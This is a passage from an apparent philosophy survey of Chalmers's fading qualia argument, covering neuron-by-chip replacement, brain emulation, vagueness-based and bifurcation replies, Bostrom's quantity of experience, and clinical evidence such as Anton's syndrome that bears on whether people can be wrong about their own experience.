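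Opponents of functionalism can use the same idea, as Mallah acknowledges. If only neurons support experience, a chip contributes no more to experience than a gap would, and Joe loses his experience piece by piece, as he might if surgeons replaced his visual neurons first. His experience would not have to fade into pale pink shirts and distant rumbles, but he would still be wrong about what he sees.

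The partial brain does make that mistake easier to believe, since it seems odd to credit a missing visual cortex with experience. Chalmers could reply that visual experience arises in the areas that receive the signals, or that a brain cut off from the shirts has the same defect as a brain with a recording. The second reply also shows why an opponent can't simply treat chips as gaps. Unlike a gap, a chip responds to a change of shirt and affects its neighbours accordingly. The two sides disagree about whether this is enough for experience.

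### From gradual replacement to a scan

In most plans for brain emulation, scientists would preserve a brain, cut it into thin sections, scan them and build a model from the results, rather than replace neurons one at a time. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, connect the two procedures by imagining a third. Billions of tiny devices enter a brain, learn how each neuron behaves, and take over all at once when someone flips a master switch. This would become gradual replacement if the devices took over one by one, and scan-and-copy if engineers used scan data to build the same set of devices somewhere else.

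To compare the procedures, Wiley and Koene assume that they all produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, rather than a software simulation. Two such brains in the same state are functional isomorphs, so organizational invariance implies that they have the same conscious experiences. Extending the argument to software still requires the further series in which engineers merge the chips.

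Wiley and Koene ask whether the original person survives, and they argue that it is a fallacy to answer differently for gradual replacement and for a scan. Organizational invariance does not settle this question, because two systems could have exactly similar experiences without being the same person.

A real emulation might differ from Robot in other ways. The scan could miss details that matter, which raises the question of grain again. The emulation might also have a simulated body, or none. Simulated eyes could provide the right inputs, but Kanai and Ma point out that if consciousness depends on how a brain regulates its body, an emulation would have to include that body.

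Even a perfect copy would have a different history. Dave has been to many basketball games, whereas an emulation of him that started running this morning only seems to remember them. Chalmers concedes that the dancing qualia argument cannot rule out an effect of history on experience. He imagines physical twins, one born in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern, who see red and green respectively when they look at the same thing. Surgeons could install one twin's circuit in the other's head, but switching between the circuits would not change that twin's past.

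Chalmers notes that the systems in the fading argument can differ in history. One could imagine a row of Dave's functional isomorphs. In the first, every part has been in use throughout Dave's life. In the second, one part came from a factory, with its settings copied from a scan. Later systems have more such parts, and the last has only such parts. If the last system had no experience because it had no past, experience would fade or end abruptly somewhere along the row, with the same consequences as before. The fading argument therefore supports the conclusion that a scanned copy would experience something, but it leaves open whether red would look the same to the copy as it does to Dave.

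Chalmers finds it implausible that history could make this difference. Past events affect experience by changing the brain, but these two brains are physically alike. Events from long ago would have to affect present experience without leaving any physical difference between the brains.

Michael Tye took the opposite side in a 2019 essay on the importance of history to phenomenology, and Block published a reply. Experience could depend on history without any mysterious force from the past. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from, and some philosophers think that what a brain state represents depends on its origins in a similar way. If what an experience is like depends on what it represents, two identical brains with different histories could have different experiences.

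A theory on which experience depends on where a brain's present settings came from would not automatically exclude a scanned emulation of Dave. The simulated neurons have their settings because Dave's neurons had them, and his had them partly because he spent years looking at red things. On such a theory, the emulation could therefore have the same relevant history as Dave. To exclude it, the theory would have to require an unbroken history in one body and explain why a copied history is not enough.

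## Whether experience could end without fading

According to the fading qualia argument, experience could disappear between Dave and Robot in only two ways. It could end abruptly, which Chalmers thinks would require a brute jump in the laws of nature, or it could fade, which would leave Joe wrong about nearly everything he feels. Critics who believe that Robot feels nothing have looked for a third way or tried to show that an abrupt ending would be less strange than it sounds.

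Mogensen suggests that ordinary experience has gaps that nobody notices, citing evidence from VanRullen (2016) and Herzog and colleagues (2020). If he is right, Chalmers's objection that surgeons could make experience blink on and off is weak. The suggestion doesn't help defend dancing qualia, since Dave stays conscious while red turns to blue. It also doesn't explain why all of a person's experience should depend on one neuron.

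### A brain without an exact boundary

Mogensen's main reply starts from a biological theory on which experience is a kind of brain activity, much as water is H₂O. On this theory, activity in silicon would not be experience even if it had the same pattern as the activity in Dave's brain, just as a clear, drinkable liquid made of other molecules would not be water.

The phrase "brain activity" is vague, as "bald" and "heap" are. Activity in a system that is 99 per cent neurons surely counts as brain activity, and activity in one that is 1 per cent neurons surely doesn't, but nobody could defend an exact cutoff in between. "Living" and "biological" are vague in the same way, so the reply is available to any theory on which experience requires living material.

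Mogensen adds an assumption about what sort of brain activity experience is, drawing on the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who associates conscious experience with a single coordinated pattern of activity across the whole brain. (Dehaene himself sees no reason why a simulation of the right brain structures could not be conscious.) Suppose Dave's experience of the basketball game is one such pattern. Because each chip does what its neuron did, the surgeons change only what the pattern is made of. It is never replaced by a different pattern, such as one that would amount to seeing pale pink shirts and hearing a distant rumble. At every stage, the only experience the patient could be having is Dave's.

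Mogensen compares this to admirers replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. At some point there is no definite answer to whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of Plato.

Suppose people could reasonably set the cut-off for "brain activity" anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent neural tissue, with the acceptable cut-offs spread evenly over that range. The next table shows what the proposal then implies for patients at different points in the series.

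| Neural tissue left | Share of cut-offs on which the patient has Dave's full experience | Share on which the patient has a fainter one | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | all | none | Full experience |
| 60% | three-quarters | none | Indeterminate |
| 50% (Joe) | half | none | Indeterminate |
| 40% | a quarter | none | Indeterminate |
| 20% | none | none | No experience |

Many philosophers treat vague statements this way, an approach called supervaluationism. They count a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Some versions add that a statement is truer when it holds on a larger share of the cut-offs. In a brain of a hundred billion neurons, 40 billion replacements would take a patient from 70 per cent neural tissue to 30, and each would make the statement "this patient is conscious"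 less true by one part in 40 billion. The statement's degree of truth declines gradually, as Chalmers's continuity argument leads one to expect of something, but the patient's experience of red does not fade to pink.

Joe, at the halfway point, says that he sees bright red. If experience cuts off after his place in the series, he has Dave's experience and is right. If it cuts off before, he has no experience at all, like Robot, who says the same thing and whom Chalmers does not count as a conscious being in error. So Joe is never both conscious and wrong about his experience, wherever the cut-off falls. The premise that rational, attentive, conscious people are not massively mistaken about their experience therefore holds along the whole series, even though Robot has no experience.

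Joe does fail to notice that he is not definitely conscious, but Mogensen sees no difficulty in this. Chalmers presents his premise as a generalization from familiar cases, but there are no uncontroversial cases of people on the borderline of consciousness to generalize from.

Mogensen acknowledges an awkward feature of the reply. Every acceptable cut-off puts the boundary at some neuron, so on supervaluationism it is true that some single replacement takes a patient from vivid experience to none, even though this is not true of any particular replacement. Chalmers could say that experience still ends abruptly and only the location of the ending is vague.

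### Whether consciousness can be borderline

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, Searle and Colin McGinn, think the reply fails because a being either has experience or doesn't. Michael Tye defended borderline cases of experience in 1996 but rejected them in his book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021). Others have argued against borderline cases at length, including Jonathan Simon in "Vagueness and zombies" (2017).

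Their view is intuitively appealing. Once you know exactly how much hair a man has, whether he is bald is only a question about how to use the word. But whether Joe's head hurts still seems a real question even when you know exactly how many neurons he has left, and it is hard to see how the answer could depend on what people are willing to call a brain.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, argues by elimination for borderline cases of consciousness. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp line between the conscious and the non-conscious, or some cases are borderline. The first two options are hard to believe, and neither easily avoids the choice between the last two. Someone who holds that every electron is conscious, for example, still has to say whether every pair of electrons and every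 scattered collection of particles is conscious too. Unless the answer is always yes, they have to accept either a sharp line or borderline cases.

Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line because most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. On global workspace theories, for instance, a state is conscious if it is widely available to other brain processes, such as memory, speech and planning. Nothing in these theories suggests exactly how widely or for how long it must be available. Some natural properties do have sharp limits, such as an electron's being in its lowest energy state, but they are rare, and the proposed bases of consciousness are not among them.

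Evolution supports the same conclusion. *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) describes a view, popular in the late twentieth century, on which experience is what cognition is like from the inside. The paper explains that this view fits with experience having come into being gradually, along with sensing, acting and learning. Mogensen also finds it unbelievable that one mutation could separate the first conscious animal from its unconscious parents. Even Chalmers has said it would be odd if adding one more element could make a system conscious.

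Borderline consciousness seems impossible because when you try to imagine it from the inside, you imagine a definite experience that happens to be dim or confused. Schwitzgebel agrees that in one sense nobody can imagine or remember borderline consciousness, but thinks it is too demanding to require that we can. Mogensen judges that there are few explicit arguments against borderline cases and that they face serious difficulties, which Geoffrey Hall set out in 2023.

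These arguments make borderline consciousness plausible somewhere in nature, but Joe would be a peculiar example of it. An animal on the borderline is presumably between no experience and very little. It might be unclear whether a jellyfish feels anything, but nobody thinks that its experience would be rich if it did. Joe would be on the borderline between no experience and the full experience of a loud, colourful basketball game, with no intermediate possibility. The statue shows that a case can be borderline in this way, since it is either a complete bronze of Aristotle or no bronze at all, but whether a statue counts as bronze matters very little.

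The reply also suits some biological theories better than others. If experience is identical to brain activity, any vagueness about whether brain activity is present is also vagueness about whether experience is present. A dualist, however, may think that brain activity produces experience through a law of nature. Such a law would presumably have to involve some exact physical quantity, and "enough neural tissue to count as a brain" does not specify an exact quantity.

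Mogensen has a strong answer for opponents who identify consciousness with brain activity and are told that borderline consciousness is impossible. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who insists that consciousness has a sharp boundary has nearly assumed that it isn't brain activity. Insisting on a sharp boundary would also count against most other theories, since nearly all of them base consciousness on something vague.

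### The ever fainter sentence

According to epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defends, vague words have exact limits that nobody can find out. "Bald", for example, stops applying at some exact number of hairs. "Brain activity" would have an exact limit too. If experience is brain activity, one particular neuron would make the difference between a patient having full, vivid experience and having none.

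Mogensen argues that epistemicists can accept this without embarrassment. He imagines writing the same sentence repeatedly in pencil, pressing a little less hard each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. The sentence is about someone called Teru, who is wearing bright yellow socks. Although the writing gets fainter, the faintest legible copy still describes the socks as bright yellow, and the next attempt describes nothing.

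An experience may degrade while what it represents stays the same. Dave's experience represents a bright red shirt, but the experience is not itself bright red, since nothing in his head is. As chips replace his neurons, the experience might gradually deteriorate while still representing the same bright red shirt, until one more replacement left too little of it to represent anything.

Joe would have no reason to notice the decline. When people attend to their experience of a blue sky, they mostly attend to the blue of the sky. Mogensen relies on a modest version of this old observation, that it is at least rare or difficult to notice features of an experience other than what it represents. Joe's experience represents what Dave's does, so Joe is not mistaken when he describes a shirt as bright red. Any other differences between the two experiences would be hard for anyone to detect.

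This defence has the advantage over the previous one that it doesn't require borderline cases of consciousness, since an epistemicist can hold that "brain activity" has a hidden sharp limit and that consciousness ends exactly there. It is also meant to reassure supervaluationists who worry that consciousness would end abruptly but at no particular point.

The comparison explains how a small physical change could take away a rich content. But Chalmers can still object that if the crucial neuron were replaced piece by piece, some tiny group of molecules would make the difference between experiencing a basketball game and experiencing nothing. Epistemicists accept similarly sharp boundaries for every vague word, and think a single hair can make the difference between being bald and not. However, the hair changes only whether a word applies, whereas the molecules would determine whether somebody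 had a headache. An epistemicist who identifies experience with brain activity has to hold that the two cases are alike, which is hard to accept without a firm commitment to both theories.

### Replacing the visual neurons first

Both of Mogensen's defences assume that the patient never has any experience except Dave's. This is easiest to believe if the surgeons replace neurons at random. If they replace all the visual neurons first, and Joe loses only his sight, he is definitely conscious and the fading argument works as before.

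Mogensen therefore has to assume a form of holism, in which no part of the brain-wide pattern produces experience by itself. On this view, the activity that encodes the roar of the crowd gives Joe an experience of sound only because it belongs to a larger pattern that brings together everything he perceives. If that larger pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has Dave's whole experience, sight included. If it doesn't, he has no experience at all. If there is no definite answer, it is indeterminate whether he has any part of Dave's experience.

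Suppose that a quarter of Dave's neurons encode visual information. Once chips have replaced all of them, 75 per cent of the brain is still neural tissue, which is above every cut-off in the table. Joe therefore definitely sees the red shirts in full colour, with a visual system made entirely of silicon. If half of Dave's neurons encoded visual information, replacing them all would make it indeterminate whether Joe saw or heard anything.

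This is a large concession for a defender of a biological theory. It means that silicon can support the visual part of an experience perfectly well, provided there are enough neurons elsewhere. It also means that replacing the neurons for hearing might take away Joe's sight, even though the surgeons had replaced his visual neurons long before. Someone who thinks that seeing red depends on the chemistry of the cells that process colour will not want to accept either consequence.

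One objection is that people who lose their visual cortex to an injury go blind but still hear. Mogensen replies that in these people, the rest of the brain forms a pattern that lacks visual information. In Joe's case the chips still contribute that information, so the pattern is the same as Dave's. The only reason to doubt that Joe's pattern is brain activity is the amount of silicon involved.

Mogensen supports his assumption with a broader view, phenomenal holism, on which a person's total experience at a time is more fundamental than its parts, and the parts are conscious only because they belong to it. Searle describes the parts as bumps or features in a unified field of consciousness. One argument for holism is that it explains why a sound and a colour you experience at the same time are always parts of a single experience of the scene. On this view, if a total experience is a brain-wide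 pattern and each part of the experience is a part of that pattern, then no part of the pattern can be conscious alone. Chalmers also accepts phenomenal holism, with some reservations, so it is awkward for him to object to Mogensen's assumption.

Others reject the holistic view. Victor Lamme's local recurrent processing theory holds that activity confined to areas at the back of the brain can produce visual experience without any brain-wide pattern. On such a theory, experience is built from separate streams, and replacing one stream should remove that part of the experience and leave the others. But Mogensen points out that a person need not be able to report or think about this local activity. If Lamme is right, even healthy people may have experiences that they cannot judge accurately, which is another reason to doubt Chalmers's premise about self-knowledge. Block, whom Mogensen calls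 arguably the most prominent philosopher now defending a biological theory, favours a local theory much like Lamme's. He therefore cannot easily use the holistic reply, but he can reject Chalmers's premise directly.

Chalmers would do best to oppose holism without accepting a local theory. Mogensen admits that this may be possible and cites an argument against holism by Geoffrey Lee (2014) that does not assume a local theory. Lee also holds that global workspace theories are compatible with experience being built from parts. Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections, though he does not discuss this in depth.

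### A tipping point

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend an abrupt ending in a different way. They accept that the laws may be continuous, but think Chalmers has fallen into what they call a gradualist trap by inferring that a gradual cause must have a gradual effect. Many systems spend nearly all their time close to a stable state, and a tiny change in conditions can make that state unstable or remove it. The system then moves to another stable state, passing through the states in between comparatively quickly.

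Their example is an equation for *H*, the vividness of a person's experience:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here *L* tracks the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values, and falls as chips replace them. The left-hand side is the rate at which vividness changes. To find the values at which *H* can settle, set that rate to zero and take out a factor of *H*:

H(L + H² − H⁴) = 0

One solution is *H* = 0, which means no experience. The others satisfy H⁴ − H² − L = 0, which is an ordinary quadratic equation in H²:

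H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2

The plus sign gives a stable value, to which *H* returns after a small disturbance. The minus sign gives an unstable value. If *H* starts above the unstable value, it settles at the stable one, and if it starts below, it falls to zero.

| *L* | Upper stable value of *H* | Watershed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| −0.2 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
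| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| below −0.25 | none | none |

As *L* falls, the stable value and the watershed move closer together until they meet at *L* = −0.25. Below that, the expression under the square root is negative, so *H* = 0 is the only value left. A patient whose vividness had held steady at about 0.71 would lose all of it after one more replacement.

In this model, experience also would not blink on and off as the surgeons removed and replaced the crucial neuron. If they put it back, *L* returns to just above −0.25, but *H* stays at zero, because zero is stable whenever *L* is negative. To bring experience back, they would have to restore neurons until *L* rose above zero, or somehow push *H* over the watershed. A drawback is that two patients with identical parts in identical functional states could differ completely, one with vivid experience and the other with none, because of how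 each had reached that point.

But some fading still occurs in the model. Between *L* = 0 and the collapse, vividness drops by 29 per cent, from 1 to 0.71, and at each stage it can stay at the reduced level indefinitely. A patient near the end of that range would insist that the shirts looked as vivid as ever, and would be wrong. This is a milder form of the mistake of seeing pale pink and calling it bright red. The size of the loss depends on where Dave begins. If he starts at *L* = 2, where the stable value is about 1.41, he loses half of his vividness before the collapse, and if he starts at −0.24 he loses about 9 per cent. A defender could choose the second starting point, but only by assuming that ordinary brains are always close to the point of collapse.

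Mogensen first objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. They say only that one should not assume otherwise. He also points out that *H* still passes through every value on its way to zero, and that the equation does not determine whether the fall is quick or slow in any ordinary sense.

The equation supports the second point. Just below the threshold, *H* stays near 0.71 for a long time because its rate of change there is close to zero. If *L* is −0.2501, *H* takes around 300 units of time to leave that region, although towards the end it halves about every 3 units. The closer *L* is to the threshold, the longer the delay. Replacing one neuron among a hundred billion would presumably shift *L* by far less than 0.0001, so a collapse that began with a single replacement could start with a very long decline. This hardly matters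 if the unit of time is a billionth of a second, but if it is a second, Joe could spend days or weeks with fading experience and not know it.

Whether a given value of *H* is stable does change abruptly at the threshold. Mogensen doubts that stability is a magnitude, so he does not count this as an exception to Chalmers's rule that one magnitude depends continuously on another. He also considers whether the presence of consciousness could depend on stability rather than on *H* itself. He argues that it could not if *H* measures vividness, because any value above zero would then mean that the person is conscious, whether or not that value is stable. He cannot see what other variable would make this proposal work.

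Real brains may have tipping points. Schwitzgebel allows that once a process in the brain's global workspace crosses a threshold, it may quickly become widely available, as water suddenly freezes, though he adds that measurements sometimes fall between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns. But such a tipping point is a change in the brain's activity, and the chips would reproduce it. Joe's brain activity is the same as Dave's throughout, so it undergoes no comparable change when he loses his experience. Sebastián and Martínez need a tipping point that depends on how many neurons are left but makes no difference to what any of them does. Their model shows that continuous laws are compatible with experience ending rapidly, which weakens Chalmers's argument from continuity, but it gives little reason to expect a rapid ending.

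### Less of the same experience

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) suggests that Joe's experience could diminish in quantity without changing in quality. He starts from the premise that two identical brains have two experiences, exactly alike, rather than sharing one. Copying a brain in severe pain would add to the pain in the world, which would be a strong moral reason not to do it.

He then argues that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. Suppose a computer runs a program that would produce experience on reliable hardware, but each of its logic gates, the components that combine ones and zeros, follows its rule only 99 per cent of the time. A run of a thousand operations will be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts. In an error-free run the computer goes through the same steps as a reliable one, which raises the question of whether it has the same experience.

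A computer whose gates were only slightly unreliable would surely still produce the experience. If the gates' outputs were completely random, the computer would not be running the program at all, whatever steps it happened to go through. Bostrom finds it implausible that some exact degree of reliability separates the two cases. He also cannot say that part of the experience is missing, since all the gates are equally unreliable. He concludes that a run with partly reliable gates might produce, say, 0.85 of an experience, with the same quality as a whole one. If a pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3, it would feel just as intense, but there would be less of it, as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache.

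On this view, Joe still sees bright red and hears a loud crowd, but there is less of the experience. He describes it correctly because its quality is the same as Dave's. Bostrom claims only to undermine Chalmers's argument, and allows that organizational invariance might be true for other reasons.

Mogensen objects that this leaves open what happens at the end of the series. If the quality stays the same all the way to Robot, then Robot is conscious, which is what Chalmers wanted to show. If it stays the same until the last step and then disappears, vivid experience ends abruptly, and Bostrom does not dispute Chalmers's case against that.

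Bostrom could answer that very little would be left to disappear. If the quantity of experience were proportional to the share of neurons, a patient with one neuron remaining would have a hundred-billionth of an experience, and losing it would be no great jump. This would greatly weaken the appeal to continuous laws, but it requires the further claim that quantity depends on how much of the brain is neural tissue. Bostrom's example of the unreliable computer does not support this claim. He assumes for the sake of his examples that a digital computer running the right program would have experiences, and quantity falls in this one because the gates follow their rules less reliably, whereas Joe's chips work as reliably as the neurons did.

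## Whether a conscious person could be wrong about all their experience

Several replies to the fading qualia argument are elaborate attempts to avoid concluding that Joe is wrong about his experience. A more direct reply is that he is wrong. On this view, Joe sees pale pink but sincerely believes that he sees bright red, and this should not seem incredible in a person whose brain is half silicon.

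### What the premise claims

Chalmers adds two conditions to his premise that a rational, attentive, conscious being is not systematically wrong about its own experience. The being must have no "functional pathology", meaning a fault in how its mind works, and it must have the right concepts, so newborn babies are not counterexamples. The premise allows occasional mistakes, because it concerns what such a being is able to do. Joe violates it because he is "incapable of getting in touch" with his experience, however hard he tries.

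One can read the premise in three ways.

| Reading | What it implies about Joe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A generalization from ordinary people | He would be an exception without precedent | Evidence that ordinary people are often badly wrong |
| A law of nature | He could not exist in the actual world | One rational, attentive, healthy person who is massively wrong |
| A truth about what experience is | The description of him contains a hidden contradiction | A coherent description of such a person |

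In 1975, Sydney Shoemaker defended a view close to the reading that treats the premise as a truth about experience. *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection* (Macpherson 2010) reconstructs his argument, which concerns a state that has all the causes and effects of pain, including the judgment that one is in pain, but feels like nothing. Shoemaker argued that if such a state were possible, nobody could know that their own pains were real. Since people do know this, he concluded, the state is impossible. This argument would rule out Robot directly, without the case of Joe.

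Macpherson rejects Shoemaker's conclusion. She thinks that introspection of a real pain is different in kind from the mistaken judgment of a being that feels nothing, so the possibility of such a mistake doesn't cast doubt on introspection of real pain. She would know that she was conscious even if everyone else on Earth felt nothing but claimed to be conscious. Chalmers cannot use Shoemaker's argument, because he grants that Joe is logically possible.

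A law of nature guaranteeing that conscious people judge their experience correctly would be strong enough for Chalmers's argument, but it would already imply most of what organizational invariance claims. All of Dave's functional isomorphs make the same judgments about their experience, so under this law every conscious one would have the experience Dave describes. Anyone who doubts invariance will therefore want evidence for the law, and Chalmers's evidence is that ordinary people can generally judge their experience accurately.

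### A blind woman who said she could see

People with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Goldenberg and colleagues described one patient, H. S., in 1995, and Macpherson reprints parts of her conversations with a doctor. H. S. said she could see his head and his white coat. He was wearing one, as doctors often do. He then covered his face with a black fan. She said she could still see his face, that he had a bit of a tan and that his haircut was normal. When he opened and shut a pair of scissors, she identified them but admitted she had guessed a little. After he silently hid them under the table, she described the handles at the top and the blades below and said she was seeing them.

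The syndrome usually follows damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, often from strokes. The damage explains the blindness but not the denial, since many people with the same kind of blindness know that they are blind. The denial can also come and go while the blindness continues. Researchers have not settled what else is needed to cause it.

They also disagree about what patients like H. S. experience. Goldenberg and colleagues thought she had visual sensations, which a sound or a suggestion could trigger. She insisted that her sensations were visual and not just mental images. If they were visual, she was right about her experience and wrong only about the world, so her case does not count against Chalmers's argument.

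Macpherson thinks it more likely that H. S. had no visual experience and confabulated, making things up without knowing it. One reason is that visual experience doesn't usually convince blind people that they can see. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, blind people have vivid hallucinations of people, animals and whole scenes, yet in one study 49 patients (82 per cent) said they always knew immediately that the hallucinations were unreal. Another reason is that H. S.'s reports closely followed the doctor's hints. If she was describing real visual experiences, then a snipping noise made scissors appear before her and a leading question made letters appear on a book, yet she wasn't alarmed, as most people would be.

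Macpherson calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. If she is right, H. S. was conscious but wrong about an entire sense. Joe would be in the same position if the surgeons replaced his visual neurons first and he lost only his sight.

Chalmers sets aside patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but believe they can see, because he thinks that they are not fully rational. They blame their failures on dim lights or the wrong glasses. Joe, the subject of the fading qualia argument, behaves normally and so has no such failures to explain. For example, if a doctor held up a fan in front of him, he would say that it was in the way.

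### Whether Joe is healthy

Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, answers that Joe has a pathology too. An experience of pink normally enables a person to judge that they are seeing something pink. Joe experiences pink but firmly judges that he is seeing bright red, so his introspection is not working.

Joe counts as healthy only if health depends entirely on the pattern of causes and effects in his brain, whatever he experiences. Block sees no neutral reason to define health this way. A functionalist could justify it by saying that function determines experience, but this is what the argument is supposed to show.

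Chalmers could instead list the conditions known to make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, and point out that Joe has none of them. Block asks why Joe's condition should be left off the list. He thinks philosophers cannot complete such a list by reflection alone, because what belongs on it depends on the mechanisms by which experience leads to judgment.

One of Block's clinical examples involves people who are paralysed on one side of the body and deny it. A doctor asks such a patient to raise the paralysed arm, and the patient says it is moving, although it stays still in plain view. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2010) argued that these patients are probably not hallucinating the movement. If so, they may be experiencing a motionless arm while claiming it moves.

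This evidence is indirect, because Block has watched many videos of these patients but has never seen anyone ask them whether they experience moving the arm. He also concedes that they are irrational in a practical way, since they fall over when they try to walk on a leg they don't know is paralysed. But he argues that a break between experience and judgment need not involve irrationality, because reasoning and deciding depend on different mechanisms from perceiving. Joe could reason perfectly well while his beliefs about his experience were disconnected from the experience itself.

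Mogensen finds Block's complaint understandable, but he thinks something bizarre is going on in Joe's case and would not be surprised if somebody repaired the argument. One possible repair is to drop the word "pathology". Patients who deny their blindness or paralysis have brain damage that changes how their brains process information, whereas every signal in Joe's brain arrives as it would in Dave's. Chalmers could therefore claim that nobody becomes massively wrong about their experience without such a change in processing.

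The repaired premise fits the patients described so far, but they all have brains made of neurons, so they provide little evidence about what a change of material would do. Block illustrates the problem with a theory he does not take very seriously, Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. Chips have no microtubules, so a supporter of the theory would expect Joe to have lost some of his experience. They would also expect him to go on talking normally, as the thought experiment guarantees, so his conversation does not refute the theory.

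### How much people experience at once

Healthy people may also be badly wrong about their experience. When asked how much they are experiencing at that moment, some people will describe a wide visual field full of detail, along with background sounds and the pressure of their shoes. Others will say they experience only one or a few things at a time, and that they had no experience of their feet until somebody mentioned shoes.

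Schwitzgebel argues that the two groups' disagreement is not merely verbal, and he doubts that their experiences differ as much as their descriptions do. If he is right on both counts, at least one group is radically mistaken, even though its members are sane and thinking carefully. He suggests that part of the trouble is that people check whether they can feel their feet by attending to them, and the attention may create the feeling, much as opening a refrigerator to check whether its light is always on turns the light on.

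A defender of Chalmers could question whether people's experiences are so alike. Some people report having no mental imagery, so large hidden differences are possible. But if Schwitzgebel is right and experience is sparse, then the many people who think it is rich believe in much detail that isn't there, as Joe does when he claims to see dozens of shades of red.

These people satisfy Chalmers's conditions better than H. S. does, because nobody would call them irrational. It is less clear that they meet the attention condition, because they disagree mainly about things they are not attending to, such as shoes and the edges of the visual field, and looking harder changes what they are trying to observe. Joe, however, is wrong about the shirt he is staring at and the headache he is complaining about. Their disagreement about how rich experience is makes it easier to believe that Joe overestimates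 the detail in his experience, but does much less to explain how he could mistake a mild twinge for a throbbing pain.

### The introspection module

Schwitzgebel's *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) sets ordinary mistakes aside and argues that Joe's mistake is what one should expect. Suppose that people find out about their experience through an introspection module, a part of the brain that queries other parts. When the question is whether the person is seeing red, the module queries the visual areas at the back of the brain, and the reply determines what the person judges.

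Suppose that surgeons have replaced Joe's visual areas with chips but left the module alone. The chips do the same job as the neurons, so they send the module the same signal. Even if the chips produce no experience of red, the module still works properly and receives the signal that normally accompanies that experience, so Joe judges that he is seeing red.

Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a green tree fifty feet away in good light. Your eyes are reliable in these conditions. Somebody then swaps the tree for a red one and installs a device that turns its red light green before it reaches you. You would still think the tree is green, and nobody would be surprised or conclude that you had become irrational.

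He admits that the module is a simplification and that introspection is probably far less tidy, but the explanation depends on few of the module's details. Chalmers's set-up guarantees that whichever parts of Joe's brain produce his judgments receive the same signals they would have received in Dave. The same explanation is therefore available as long as those parts are separate from the ones that produce visual experience.

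Perhaps experiencing red is nothing more than the introspection module representing red. In that case, replacing the visual areas would leave Joe's experience untouched. Schwitzgebel replies that the surgeons could then replace the module itself. The new module would represent red in the same functional way, and the person would have no concept or memory suited to noticing a change in experience. He compares this to seeing a slightly different maroon after a blink, though he concedes that the change in Chalmers's example is much larger. His reply needs the further assumption that the module must be made of the right material to produce experience. If representing red were all there was to experiencing it, a silicon module that represented red would produce the experience too.

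The comparison with the tree also works better for some opponents than for others. You can normally trust your eyes because the colour of the leaves affects the light that reaches you. If an experience of red is a chemical process in Dave's neurons, that process helps to send the signal to his introspection module, so the experience affects his judgment too. Joe's chips are then like the device in front of the tree, because both replace the usual source of a signal without changing the signal.

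A dualist may instead think that neurons produce experience as a side effect that influences nothing else in the brain. On that view, Dave's experience never affected his judgments. He is right about it only because the neurons that produce his judgments also happen to produce the matching experience. The model can still predict Joe's mistake, but it no longer explains why anyone's introspection should be reliable, and the tree is no longer a useful comparison.

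### Experience at the back of the brain

Some neuroscientific theories separate visual experience from the processes behind a person's reports. When light reaches the eye, signals travel forward through the brain's visual areas. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, in what neuroscientists call recurrent processing. On Lamme's local theory, this two-way exchange can be enough for visual experience, even if the person can't report it.

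Block, who favours a similar theory, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is having an experience, from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, speech and action. If the two have different bases in the brain, one could occur without the other in a healthy person.

A patient with damage affecting awareness of the left side is a possible example. Block (2001) describes a study by Rees and colleagues in which the patient clearly saw a picture of a face or a house on the left when it appeared alone. When another picture appeared on the right at the same time, the patient reported seeing only that one. The picture on the left still activated the same visual pathway, in the same place and with the same timing, as pictures the patient did see.

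The patient may have experienced the left-hand picture without being able to report it, or the brain may have processed it unconsciously. Asking the patient cannot settle which. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block proposes starting with clear cases, in which people are completely confident about their experience and nobody has reason to doubt them. Researchers would identify the kind of brain activity that underlies experience in those cases, then look for it where people cannot report anything.

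Block also cites babies aged about six to eleven months, who distinguish colours almost as well as adults do but, without special training, don't use colour in their reasoning. He concludes that they experience colours without having cognitive access to them. This supports his distinction between experience and cognitive access, but it doesn't contradict Chalmers's premise, which excludes beings without the relevant concepts.

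On Block's interpretation, the babies and the patient have experiences they cannot report, whereas Joe reports vivid experiences he does not have. A loose connection between experience and report might allow both kinds of error, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. If Macpherson is right about H. S., her case is an example of Joe's kind of error.

A local theory also doesn't by itself imply that Joe's experience fades. His chips send signals back and forth just as Dave's neurons do, so if recurrent processing is enough for experience regardless of what carries it out, Joe sees bright red. Block expects Joe's experience to fade because he also thinks that experience depends on biological machinery. The local theory then helps him explain how Joe could fail to notice.

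### Mistakes that nobody could correct

Chalmers's best answer to this evidence is that the people involved could, in principle, discover their mistakes. People who overestimate how much detail they see can test themselves by fixing their gaze on one point, and people who miss a change can be shown it. A person with Anton's syndrome may stop denying their blindness while still blind.

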